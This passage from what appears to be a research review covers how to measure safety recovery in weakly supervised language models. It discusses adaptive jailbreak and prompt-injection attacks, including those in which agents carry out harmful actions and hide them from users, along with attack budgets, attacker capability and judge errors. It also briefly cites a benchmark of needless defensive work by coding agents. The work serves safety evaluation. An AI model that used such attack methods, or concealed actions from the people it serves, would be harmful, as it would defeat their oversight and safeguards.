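None of the multilingual studies discussed here trained a strong student on a weaker model's English safety labels and compared it with its supervisor and ceiling model in other languages. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues doesn't describe such an experiment either, but it covers a study that trained open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, a stronger model. Even with this stronger teacher, jailbreak success rose by up to 16.6 points until the researchers removed ambiguous refusals from the training data, so a weak supervisor's mistakes could plausibly do similar harm.

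Hong and colleagues came closest to the weak-to-strong design. They used three-billion-parameter English reward models to choose between answers in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese, then trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on those choices. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose by up to 9.3 points. But the test measured instruction following rather than safety, and there was no ceiling model trained on correct preferences.

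Krasnodębska and colleagues have most of what a first test would need, including checked English data, 12 test languages, and an 8B model and a larger one, both trained on correct labels. The test would also need a 70B model trained on the 8B model's choices between the English answers.

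## Attacks optimized against the model under test

The Korean and Slovenian test requests did not depend on the model being tested, but an adaptive attacker watches how that model responds and keeps whatever works. The attack success rate therefore depends on the attacker's access, budget and skill as well as on the model. Some attackers see only the model's answers, some also see its output probabilities, and some have its weights.

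### Why a fixed attack set overstates robustness

A low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks may mean only that a model can handle familiar attacks, as with the altered texts in AdvGLUE++. Such a set usually contains attacks that worked on an earlier model, and developers often study or train on them while designing a defence.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original papers for most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. With a large computing budget, attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one model trained to resist prompt injection, the attack success rate rose from 2% on a fixed benchmark to 96%. The most resistant filter tested still failed 71% of the time. The researchers checked the successful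 attacks by hand, so lenient automatic judges don't explain the difference.

These percentages can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks differed and Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best against each defence. They also tested only whether a defence would break, not how much effort it took to break it, so some of the defences may still make attacks harder.

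Fixed copies of an attack can also make it look weaker than it is. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tests techniques from several earlier papers, one of which had reported 98% success on GPT-4o. The techniques, rebuilt as fixed templates, succeeded in none of 40 trials on newer models. With so few trials, the true rate could still be about 7%. The result is also weak evidence about how often an attacker would succeed by revising the templates after each failure.

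### One attempt or many

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of how the attack budget can distort a comparison. One study reported 89% success for its own method, using the most promising of 392 answers to each request, and 31% for a rival that was allowed only one answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

Repetition alone can be a strong attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 160 unaltered requests from Llama 2 7B Chat, a judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the requests. The best sophisticated attack in an earlier study of that model had scored 88%, though with a different judge. (Answering many of these requests would have done little harm, so the 83% shows the effect of repetition better than it shows how unsafe the model is.)

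Giving every model the same number of attempts is necessary but not sufficient, because models can change places as the number grows. If attempts are independent and request $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ each time, the attack success rate after $N$ attempts is

$$\text{ASR}(N) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - (1-p_i)^N\right]$$

Suppose each attempt at any request has a 1% chance of succeeding against model A. Against model B, the chance per attempt is 5% for half the requests and 0.01% for the other half.

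| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 50.2% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 54.8% |

Model A would look safer than model B after 10 attack attempts but much less safe after 1,000. The ranking of a student and its ceiling model could reverse in this way if weak labels taught the student to refuse some kinds of request very firmly and others hardly at all.

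*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) derives a similar crossing from a statistical model of repeated attacks and tests it with up to 10,000 attempts on each of 400 harmful requests. Earlier researchers extrapolated attack success with a power law, in which the share of requests that survive falls at a constant rate on a logarithmic scale. In Biroli's data the fall kept getting steeper, so a power law fitted to the first 100 attempts poorly predicted the results at 10,000. Biroli's five-parameter model predicted them much better, but it assumes that attempts are independent, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from their failures. The only safe way to measure how often those attackers succeed is to run the attack at the budget of interest.

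Larger budgets also give the judge more chances to wrongly flag a safe answer. On the same set of answers, one of Biroli's automatic judges flagged 4.4% as unsafe and another flagged 0.3%. Human reviewers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. If a judge wrongly flags one safe answer in 200, then after 100 attempts per request, 39% of requests will be counted as successful attacks even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

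### The attacker's own capability

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model attacked another. To make the attackers cooperate, the researchers first removed their safety training. The attackers saw only the targets' answers and had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. A single classifier, which took no part in the attacks, judged all the results. The researchers measured each model's capability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

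An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its own score. For a given attacker, success fell sharply once the target's score was higher. The researchers fitted a curve to each target:

$$\text{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\left[\text{logit}(a) - \text{logit}(t)\right] + b, \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ is the target's. The median curve has $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, which gives a success rate of 31% when the attacker and target are equally capable.

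This has an awkward consequence for weak-to-strong experiments, in which the student is by design more capable than its supervisor. Take a supervisor that scores 30% on MMLU-Pro and a student that scores 70%. The median curve predicts these attack success rates:

| Attacker's MMLU-Pro score | Against the supervisor | Against the student |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 80% | 96% | 54% |

The student's predicted robustness to the weaker attacker is based only on its general capability, so it isn't evidence that the student's training worked. A better attacker would break the student more than half the time. The ceiling model is as capable as the student, so the weaker attacker would probably fail against both, and comparing them would show little about the effect of the labels. Experimenters therefore need to fix the attacker's strength before the test and report it with the results.

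General capability only roughly predicts how well a model attacks or resists attack. Four early Llama models resisted attack far better than their capability scores predicted, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training. Specialized training can also make a model a much stronger attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI model trained to find prompt injections, using computing power comparable to some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. On scenarios outside its training, it found more successful attacks than human red-teamers. It also outperformed GPT-5.5 when both could query the target equally often.

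Human attackers are hard to place on this scale. In a subset of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, people collectively succeeded in every case, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. Panfilov and colleagues, however, forecast that people will become less effective as models surpass them. The human attacks in the Nasr tests came from a competition with more than 500 entrants, so a single hired expert might have done much worse. A report on human red-teaming should therefore state how many people took part, how experienced they were and how long they worked.

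### Similar refusals, different robustness

A student model trained on another model's output might learn to refuse as its supervisor does without becoming as hard to attack. Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025) found a case of this in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, although the teacher was not weaker than the student. They trained a base Llama 2 model on answers from Llama2-7B-Chat, a robust model of the same size. On ordinary harmful requests, the student was almost as safe as models trained on preferences, and safer on average than one of them. But an attack with full access to the weights raised its rate of harmful answers by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps. The attack had no effect on Llama2-7B-Chat after the same number of steps.

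The other models trained only to imitate example answers were also easy to break, whereas most of those trained on preferences held up well. But the models also differed in size, data and developer, and some of the preference-trained ones had undergone extensive red-teaming, so these results are not enough to conclude that weak supervisors should supply preferences instead of answers. In the one controlled comparison, Meade and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model both ways on the same dataset, and both versions were equally easy to break. The researchers suspect that the model or the dataset was too small for preference training to work properly.

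The robust models had also been tested against only a few kinds of attack. Meade and colleagues mainly used one kind, which Nasr and colleagues consider unreliable against language models, so its failure is weak evidence that another method would fail.

Models with the same attack success rate can differ in how likely they are to begin a harmful answer. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful requests. When each model gave its most likely answer, the attack success rate was 0% for all four. The researchers then estimated how likely each model was to begin a harmful answer if its words were sampled at random according to its own probabilities. The estimates were 0.2% for a Llama model, 0.4% for two Qwen models and 21% for a Mistral model.

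They define susceptibility at a budget of $q$ queries as the highest such probability for any prompt the attacker has found so far:

$$\text{GAS}(q) = \max_{x \in \{x_0, \dots, x_q\}} H(x)$$

where $x_0$ is the original request and $H(x)$ is the probability of a harmful continuation of prompt $x$. With 18 prewritten attack templates, the ordinary attack success rate reached 100% for three of the models. Susceptibility still separated them, at about 91% for the Qwen models and 78% for Mistral. Mistral had been the most fragile of the four without an attacker, so a test without attacks would have ranked it below the Qwen models and a test with them above.

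This measure could help when a student and its ceiling model both score 0% or both score 100%. It can't replace the attack success rate, because it covers only the most likely eight-token openings of an answer and depends on another model to judge them. Its rank correlation with how often the models produced harmful answers was between 0.53 and 0.73.

### Public attacks on deployed models

Commercial developers can give their models far better supervision than a weak-to-strong experiment allows, so public red-teaming of their models gives some idea of how robust a ceiling model might be. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They placed prompt injections in material such as emails, code and web pages. To succeed, they usually had to make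 the model carry out a harmful action and conceal it from the user.

Attackers broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates look low partly because they are per attempt. Attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas.

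More capable models were only slightly more robust in this competition, and the correlation could be due to chance. Dziemian and colleagues think that the model family and its training matter more, which fits the exceptional early Llama models. The competition tested hidden instructions rather than openly harmful requests, and attackers could see more of the conversation than they usually could in practice, so its percentages can't be converted into safe-response rates.

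These models are now more than a generation old, but later ones have failed too. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red found working attacks against every model in the GPT-5 series up to GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, its most robust model at the time, though the researchers describe robustness as far from solved. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition ran further rounds until August 2026, and a larger public contest now targets agents in the software that developers deploy.

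A ceiling model trained on correct labels in a small experiment would probably do no better than these products under sustained attack, so any score that uses that model as the standard is harder to interpret.

### Reusing one model's attacks on another

Replaying attacks that succeeded on one model against the other two gives misleading results, although it takes less work than attacking all three separately. The replayed attacks were selected because they worked on the first model, and they may exploit weaknesses that the others don't share. Meade and colleagues found that attacks built against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model failed on the 13-billion-parameter version, and vice versa.

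Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from their competition on all the models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the easiest model to break in the live competition, but it resisted the replayed attacks better than Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier did. The replayed set contained more attacks from the less robust models, which is one reason its scores can't replace a live test.

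The invented figures below show how this can affect PGR. Each row gives the attack success rates for one set of attacks, and PGR uses the corresponding safe-response rates.

| Attacks built on | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model separately | 90% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| The supervisor only | 90% | 10% | 8% | 98% |
| The student only | 60% | 70% | 30% | −33% |
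| The ceiling model only | 55% | 35% | 50% | 400% |

The three models are the same in every row. Attacks built on the supervisor are the most tempting to reuse, because attacking a small model takes little compute. They also produce the most flattering result that is still believable. A reader could easily take 98% as proof that weak supervision had passed on nearly all the available robustness.

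Replays are still useful as a supplement. If attacks built on the supervisor work much better on the student than on the ceiling model, the student probably inherited some of the supervisor's weaknesses through the labels. The rates of 10% and 8% in the table give little sign of this.

### A fresh attack on all three models

A fair test of weakly supervised models would go as follows.

1. Choose the attacker before seeing any results. Record its capability, any special training and what it can see of the target.
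2. Give it the same harmful requests and the same maximum number of queries for the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model.
3. Start afresh on each model, with no attacks or notes carried over from the others.
4. Score every answer with the same judge, and have people check a sample from each model.
5. Repeat the attack several times, and plot the share of requests broken against the number of queries, with one curve per model.
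6. Give all three models harmless requests too.

Experimenters can equalize attack budgets by queries or by computing power. A query to a larger model takes more computing power, so an attacker with a fixed number of GPU hours would get fewer attempts at the student and the ceiling model than at the supervisor. Counting queries avoids this bias, though experimenters should also report the computing power used. If the attacker trains against its target, as GPT-Red does, the amount of training must also be the same for each model.

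Starting afresh with each model is harder for people, who remember what worked. Dziemian and colleagues hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, but participants could still reuse a successful strategy on the next model. Randomly assigning each person to only one of the three models would prevent this but would require more people.

As in the multilingual tests, a shared judge can still make different errors on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have a true attack success rate of 50%, but a judge that is 80% accurate on each gives rates of 46% and 60%. The repeated runs matter because an attack's success depends heavily on chance. Two of three attacks that Meade and colleagues optimized on the larger Llama 2 chat model failed on every request.

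The attacker also has to succeed more often against fragile models than robust ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how much evidence a failed attack provides. If a red-teaming campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure makes the odds that a model is safe nine times higher. If it breaks 90% of both, its failure is no evidence of safety. Similarly, an attacker that always breaks both the student and the ceiling model, or never breaks either, can't show whether the weak labels made a difference. Plotting attack success against budget makes it more likely that a difference between the models will appear somewhere on the curves. Experimenters should still choose the budget for reporting PGR in advance, so that they can't pick whichever point looks best.

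No published study appears to have measured how much safety behaviour weakly supervised models recover under attacks optimized against them. Ye and colleagues compared the weak supervisor, the weakly supervised model and the ceiling model on safety tasks, but without an attacker. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a fixed set of attacks. The image comparisons lacked a score for a weak supervisor or a ceiling model.

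## Scoring recovery when the ceiling model also fails

In such an experiment, a determined attacker would probably break the ceiling model on most requests too, and PGR would then compare the student with a model that is itself unsafe. The invented safe-response rates below, for the same three models on four tests, show how PGR behaves when this happens. Under the adaptive attack, a request counts as safely handled only if the attacker uses the whole budget without success. Headroom closed is the student's gain over the supervisor divided by the distance from the supervisor's score to 100%.

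| Test | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling model | PGR | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 82% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| Left-out harm category | 60% | 66% | 80% | 30% | 15% |
| Low-resource language | 20% | 22% | 25% | 40% | 2.5% |
| Adaptive attack | 8% | 9% | 7% | −100% | 1.1% |

### Why the two scores disagree

Both scores are lower on the left-out category than on the ordinary test. The student's gain over the supervisor halves, from 12 points to 6, while the gap between supervisor and ceiling stays at 20 points, so PGR also halves. Headroom closed falls by more than half because the supervisor is also less safe on the left-out category, which increases the headroom from 30 points to 40.

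In the low-resource language the scores move in opposite directions. PGR rises to 40% because correct English labels would have added only five points and the student gained two of them. Headroom closed drops to 2.5% because the student still fulfils 78% of the harmful requests. Both figures are correct, since using weak labels instead of correct ones lost only three points and the student is still unsafe. But a developer who looked only at PGR would think the student copes better with this language than with the left-out category, where it is three times as likely to respond safely.

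Under attack, the student is the safest of the three models but has the worst PGR. It scored one point above its supervisor and the ceiling model scored one point below, so PGR is 1 divided by −1. The headroom closed, 1.1%, is a fairer measure because the three models score almost the same.

### Faults of PGR

When the ceiling model scores only slightly above the supervisor, PGR magnifies any difference between student and supervisor, whether it is noise or a real effect. Jeon and colleagues report an extreme example without distribution shift. On reviews by familiar Amazon customers, their Llama supervisors scored 69.74% and the ceiling model 71.33%. A student trained on a Bayesian combination of three supervisors' labels scored 66.29%, which is 3.45 points below the supervisors. Because the gap between supervisors and ceiling was only 1.59 points, the reported PGR is −218%. On ImageNet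 photographs, the same method lost 4.92 points, but PGR was only −24% because the ceiling model was almost 20 points above the supervisor.

The loss on the reviews was real, since results varied by only about 0.1 points between runs. Noise is a greater worry in the medical exam results, where the gap between the weak supervisor and the ceiling was 1.9 points for the smaller student. Eight training methods produced accuracies between 24.7% and 26.5%, about what guessing would give on four-option questions, yet the share of the gap they recovered (PGR) ranged from −53% to 43%.

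When the ceiling model scores below the supervisor, the sign of PGR is reversed. In the privacy experiment by Pawelczyk and colleagues, the supervisor reproduced 14% of the email text and the student 26%. If the ceiling model reproduced, say, 30%, scoring each model by the share of text it did not reproduce gives

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{74 - 86}{70 - 86} = 75\%$$

for a student that leaks almost twice as much as its supervisor. In the same way, a student that handled only 5% of the attacked requests safely would have a PGR of 300% in the table above. If supervisor and ceiling score exactly the same, PGR has no value at all.

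PGR can also be high when the student handles almost no requests safely. If the supervisor handles 2% of requests safely, the student 4.7% and the ceiling model 5%, PGR is 90%.

### Raw rates and differences

The simplest alternative is to report the three safe-response rates: $w$ for the supervisor, $s$ for the student and $c$ for the ceiling model. Readers can calculate PGR from them, and can see at once that 22% is a dangerous result. But covering 14 harm categories in 12 languages would require 504 rates. The rates are also hard to compare between tests, because one set of requests may be harder to refuse than another.

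Chouldechova and colleagues argue that rates are comparable only if they estimate the same underlying quantity. They liken some comparisons of attack success to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. For each rate, a report should therefore describe the requests, the attack budget and the rule for what counts as fulfilling a request.

Two differences are more specific measures. The *gain*, $s - w$, is how much safer the student is than its supervisor, and the *shortfall*, $c - s$, is how much safety it lost by training on weak labels. Neither involves division, so a narrow gap can't inflate them, and a failing ceiling model can't reverse the sign of the gain. In the low-resource language, the gain is 2 points and the shortfall is 3.

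Equal differences in percentage points can mean very different things. A rise from 20% to 22% leaves a model about as dangerous as before, while a rise from 97% to 99% removes two thirds of its failures. A small shortfall may also mean only that both models fail. Under attack, the shortfall is −2 points, which would look excellent if the raw rates weren't shown with it.

### Headroom closed

*Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a study of models that train on their own checked answers, gives a reason to divide by the room for improvement. For the same training effort, a skill that starts lower will usually gain more points. The paper therefore reports

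$$\text{headroom closed} = \frac{s - b}{100 - b}$$

where $b$ is the score before training. To check that low-scoring skills don't improve more merely because they are low, the researchers also compare the skill of interest with another that started about equally low. A safety experiment could do the same with a second behaviour that the weak labels had nothing to do with.

The meaning of the score depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues used the untrained target model, so their scores measure what training added. With the supervisor as the baseline, as in the table, the score also includes whatever the student gained from being larger. Both choices keep the reference point at 100%, so a ceiling model's failures can't inflate the student's score.

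Headroom closed also has a small denominator when the baseline is already safe, so a fall from 98% to 97% scores −50%. A perfect safety score may be unattainable, for instance if the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, or undesirable, because the model would have to refuse borderline requests that it should answer. Most importantly, headroom closed doesn't show whether the labels limited the student. A student that closes 2.5% of the headroom might have done no better with perfect labels, and checking this requires a ceiling model.

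### A ceiling model trained for robustness

Another option is to keep the PGR formula and use a better ceiling. The experimenters train a second copy of the strong model on correct labels, with adversarial examples or with data in the tested language, and use its score $c_r$:

$$\text{PGR}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{s - w}{c_r - w}$$

If this model handled 50% of attacked requests safely, the student's PGR would be 1/42, or about 2%, instead of −100%. Pawelczyk and colleagues used a ceiling model that was partly of this kind.

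A ceiling model trained for robustness differs from the student in both its labels and its training method. Keeping the ordinary ceiling as well separates the two effects, as it does for a left-out category or a new language. The student falls 41 points short of the robust ceiling. The missing robustness training accounts for 43 points and weak labels for −2, meaning that the student scored 2 points above the ordinary ceiling. A fairer test of weak supervision would give the student the same robustness training, using the supervisor's labels, and compare it with the robust ceiling.

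A robust ceiling model takes more resources to train, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues suggest that it may not stay robust. If the attacker also breaks this model on nearly every request, the gap closes again and the modified PGR has all the faults of the original.

### Robustness beyond what ordinary accuracy predicts

Models that do better on ordinary tests usually do better on shifted ones too. A student may therefore lose to the ceiling model in a left-out category simply because it was already behind on ordinary requests. *Effective robustness* is the part of a model's performance under distribution shift that its ordinary performance doesn't predict. Taori and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for image classifiers, and *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022) applies it to language models. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution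 Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (2021) gives the formula as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f))$$

where $\text{acc}_{\text{in}}$ is model $f$'s accuracy on the ordinary test and $\text{acc}_{\text{out}}$ its accuracy on the shifted one. The function $\beta$ is a trend fitted to many baseline models. Researchers usually fit a straight line after converting each accuracy $p$ to $\log(p/(1-p))$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%.

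For safety behaviour, the baseline models could be copies of the strong model trained on different amounts of correctly labelled data. As a rough illustration, a line through only the supervisor and the ceiling model in the table predicts that a model that handles 82% of ordinary requests safely will handle about 71% safely in the left-out category. The student handles 66%, so its effective robustness is −5 points. It trails the ceiling model by 14 points in that category. Its weaker ordinary score accounts for 9 of them, and the other 5 would be an extra loss under the shift. Weak labels could cause such a loss by teaching the student a cue that works only on familiar categories, as with the keyword student. But two models are far too few for a real fit, and 5 points could easily be noise.

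*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) gives good empirical support for this adjustment. It reports that ordinary error predicted error under shift better than any other measure taken on ordinary data, and it recommends adjusting robustness comparisons for ordinary error. Error on other shifted datasets was an even better predictor, so a student's results in several left-out categories may predict its performance in the next unfamiliar category better than its ordinary score does.

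The measure is less useful for deciding whether a model is safe to use. The 2021 paper warns that an effectively robust model can still have low accuracy. For example, a student predicted to score 10% that scored 15% would be effectively robust but still inaccurate. The choice of ordinary test also matters. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) notes that the original version relies on a single ordinary test set, which is a problem when the models learned from different data. The same problem could arise when the supervisor and student have different pretraining.

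There is also little reason to expect a reliable trend between ordinary performance and performance under adaptive attack. Standard CLIP, for example, did well on ordinary pictures but failed completely on attacked ones. Nobody should adjust scores using a line through the supervisor and ceiling model in the attack row of the table, because it would slope downwards, implying that models that are safer on the ordinary test are easier to break.

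### The attack budget needed to succeed

When every model eventually fails, the experimenter can measure how long each one lasts. One version is the number of queries after which the attacker has broken half of the requests:

$$B_{50} = \min\{N : \text{ASR}(N) \ge 50\%\}$$

Suppose the attacker had up to 1,000 queries per request against each model in the table, and had succeeded on half the requests after 40 queries per request for the supervisor, 160 for the student and 320 for the ceiling model. The safe-response rates of 8%, 9% and 7% don't reflect these differences. Reaching that point requires four times as many queries for the student as for its supervisor, but half as many as for the ceiling model, so weak supervision did pass on some resistance.

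Unlike an average, the halfway point can be found without guessing how many queries the unbroken requests would have needed. If the attacker never breaks half of the requests, the result is "more than 1,000". The measure depends heavily on the attacker, and a better one might need only five queries for any of the models. Extra queries make little difference to an automated attacker, which can send 160 as easily as 40. But a person typing them by hand might give up, and a developer who suspends suspicious accounts might catch the attacker in time.

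### Confidence intervals for a ratio

A safe-response rate measured on a sample of requests is uncertain, and PGR combines the uncertainty of three of them. If $\sigma_w$, $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_c$ are the standard errors of the rates, and the errors are independent, the standard error of PGR is approximately

$$\text{SE}(\text{PGR}) \approx \frac{1}{|c-w|}\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \text{PGR}^2\,\sigma_c^2 + (1-\text{PGR})^2\,\sigma_w^2}$$

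With 1,000 requests in each test, this comes to 7 percentage points of PGR on the ordinary test and 32 on the low-resource language test. Most of the difference is due to the gap, which is 20 points on the ordinary test and 5 on the low-resource one.

The approximation fails when the gap itself might be close to zero. A method from the statistician Edgar Fieller still works. PGR equals some value $\rho$ exactly when the student's score is a blend of the other two:

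$$s - (1-\rho)\,w - \rho\,c = 0$$

For each possible $\rho$, one can check whether the left-hand side differs significantly from zero. The values that pass this check form the confidence interval. For the four tests, the 95% intervals are:

| Test | PGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 45% to 74% |
| Left-out harm category | 30% | 10% to 48% |
| Low-resource language | 40% | −60% to 126% |
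| Adaptive attack | −100% | Any value |

The attack data are consistent with any value of PGR. The estimate of headroom closed is much more precise, with an interval from about −2% to 4%, because its denominator is 92 points.

These calculations treat the three models' errors as independent. But all three answer the same requests, and a request that is hard for one tends to be hard for the others, so the true intervals are often narrower. A bootstrap can account for this. The experimenter resamples the requests with repeats allowed, keeping the three models' results for each request together, then recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times.

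*ParanoiaEval* (2026), a benchmark of needless defensive work by coding agents, uses 10,000 such resamples. Each of its 200 units is a pair of related tasks, and the resampling keeps each pair together with all its repeated runs. A multilingual safety test should likewise keep all translations of a request together, because they are not independent samples.

Bootstrapping doesn't make a ratio with an unstable denominator reliable. In the attack row, the gap would change sign in about a fifth of independent resamples, so the PGRs would jump between large positive and large negative values. *Conducting the non-inferiority test for the means with unknown coefficient of variation*, a paper on clinical trials, develops both bootstrap and approximation-based tests for a similar ratio. Fieller's method has an advantage for PGR because its interval is visibly useless when the test is uninformative.

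With repeated training runs, averaging the PGRs can give a different result from averaging the scores first, as probably happened in Jeon and colleagues' image experiments. The difference is much larger when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is narrow. For example, the supervisor might score 20% and the student 22% in both of two runs in the low-resource language, while the ceiling model scores 21% in one and 29% in the other. The PGRs are then 200% and 22%, which average 111%, but averaging the scores first gives a PGR of 40%. *ParanoiaEval* calculated a relative reduction both ways, and the results differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Averaging the scores first is safer when the gap is narrow.

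Resampling requests also leaves out the variation between training runs. Jeon and colleagues' supervisors differed by several points on unfamiliar pictures when only their random initialization changed. An experiment with a single supervisor can therefore yield precise rates that are a poor guide to the results from another supervisor. Three runs are too few to estimate this variation well, but reporting each run's results gives readers some idea of it.

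A confidence interval doesn't cover mistakes by the judge either. If people check a sample of each model's answers, the experimenter can estimate the judge's detection rate $t$ and false-alarm rate $f$, and reverse the earlier formula for judging errors to correct the measured attack success rate $a'$:

$$a = \frac{a' - f}{t - f}$$

Suppose the judge never flags a safe answer, but catches 98% of the ceiling model's harmful answers and only 95% of the student's. Correcting for the missed answers raises the ceiling model's attack success rate from the 93% in the table to 94.9%, and the student's from 91% to 95.8%, which makes the ceiling model the safer of the two. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each target model and correcting the rates where it differs significantly.

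### A minimum gap before reporting PGR

One way to avoid meaningless ratios is to report PGR only when the ceiling model is clearly better than the supervisor. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) uses the same formula to measure how much of a stronger model's ability a weaker one gains from fine-tuning. It includes only tasks on which the stronger model leads by at least four standard errors.

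Medical statisticians sometimes calculate a similar ratio: how much of a treatment's effect on patients can be explained by its effect on an earlier sign, such as a change in the retina. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* warns that this ratio can be greater than one, and that its confidence intervals are wide unless the treatment effect exceeds four standard errors. *Assessing surrogate heterogeneity in real world data using meta-learners* notes that a related version is undefined when the treatment has no overall effect.

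Drug trials with three groups are an even closer parallel. One group receives a new drug (the student), one an established drug (the ceiling model) and one a placebo (the supervisor). *The generalized inference on the ratio of mean differences* reviews ways to test what fraction of the established drug's effect the new one retains, which has the same form as PGR. The placebo group is meant to show that the trial can detect an effect at all. According to *Testing non-inferiority of a new treatment in three-arm clinical trials*, a comparison of the two drugs is unconvincing without such evidence. *Simultaneous confidence intervals for an extended Koch-Röhmel design in three-arm non-inferiority trials* gives asthma and depression as typical uses of the three-group design, because the established drug's effect varies so much in those conditions. An attack that breaks the supervisor and the ceiling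 model equally often is like a trial in which the established drug did no better than placebo.

With 1,000 requests, the gap is 11.5 standard errors on the ordinary test, 10 in the left-out category, 2.7 in the low-resource language and −0.8 under attack. Only the first two pass the rule. The 5-point gap in the low-resource language would need about 2,200 requests to reach four standard errors, while the gap on the ordinary test would need 120.

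A statistically clear gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model can still be too small for scoring recovery. In Jeon and colleagues' Amazon results, the gap of 1.59 points was about 15 times the two models' combined run-to-run deviation, so a rule based on that variation would have accepted the recovery score of −218%. It makes sense to require a minimum gap in points too, perhaps ten. Ten is arbitrary, but the judges that Wan and colleagues compared differed by several points on identical answers, so a much smaller gap could come from the choice of judge.

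Experimenters should set both limits before seeing the results, and should still publish the raw rates of every test that fails them, so that tests on which all the models are unsafe don't disappear from the report. Selecting tests by their measured gap also favours tests whose gap was overestimated by chance, which makes the remaining PGRs slightly too low.

### Averages and the worst case

The four tests are better reported separately than combined into one number. The average of the four PGRs is 7.5%, but it would be 57.5% if the ceiling model had handled 9% of the attacked requests safely instead of 7%, with the same student and supervisor. Averaging the safe-response rates first gives 39.5% for the supervisor, 44.75% for the student and 50.5% for the ceiling model, and a PGR of 48%. This PGR is more stable, but it mostly reflects the two tests with wide gaps, and readers can't tell from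 it that the attacker broke 91% of the requests.

Chen and colleagues' geometric mean gives more weight to poor results than an ordinary average does. For headroom closed in the four tests, the geometric mean is 6.4% and the ordinary average is 14.6%. The geometric mean suits a developer who wants progress on every test. It is harsh under attack, where chance alone can turn a one-point gain into a loss and so reduce the whole score to zero.

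The lowest safe-response rate, 9% here, is the most relevant figure if attackers can choose where to attack. But the lowest of many noisy results tends to be too low. If a student's true safe-response rate were 85% in each of 14 harm categories, and the test had 100 requests per category, the lowest measured rate would be about 79% on average. Testing the lowest-scoring category again with new requests would correct for this.

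Averages can also hide differences between individual requests. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) studies methods for making a model perform as if it had never seen leaked test questions. If half of the questions end up too easy for the model and the other half too hard by the same amount, the average gap is zero even though the model's performance is off on every question. The paper therefore averages the absolute difference for each question.

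Similarly, a student and ceiling model that each handle 90% of requests safely have a PGR of 100%, even if they fail on completely different requests. The student would then be unsafe on requests that it would have handled safely if trained on correct labels. Experimenters can report the share of requests that the ceiling model handles safely and the student doesn't. On the ordinary test in the table, this share could be from 8% to 18%. Some disagreement comes from randomness in the answers, so it helps to train a second ceiling model and measure how often the two ceiling models disagree.

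### Refusing harmless requests

None of the scores so far penalizes needless refusals. To see how much this can matter, suppose that in the left-out category the supervisor also refuses 10% of harmless requests, the student 30% and the ceiling model 5%. Subtracting these from the safe-response rates gives 50, 36 and 75 points. PGR calculated from the differences is

$$\frac{36 - 50}{75 - 50} = -56\%$$

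instead of 30%. The student handled more harmful requests safely largely because it refused more of everything.

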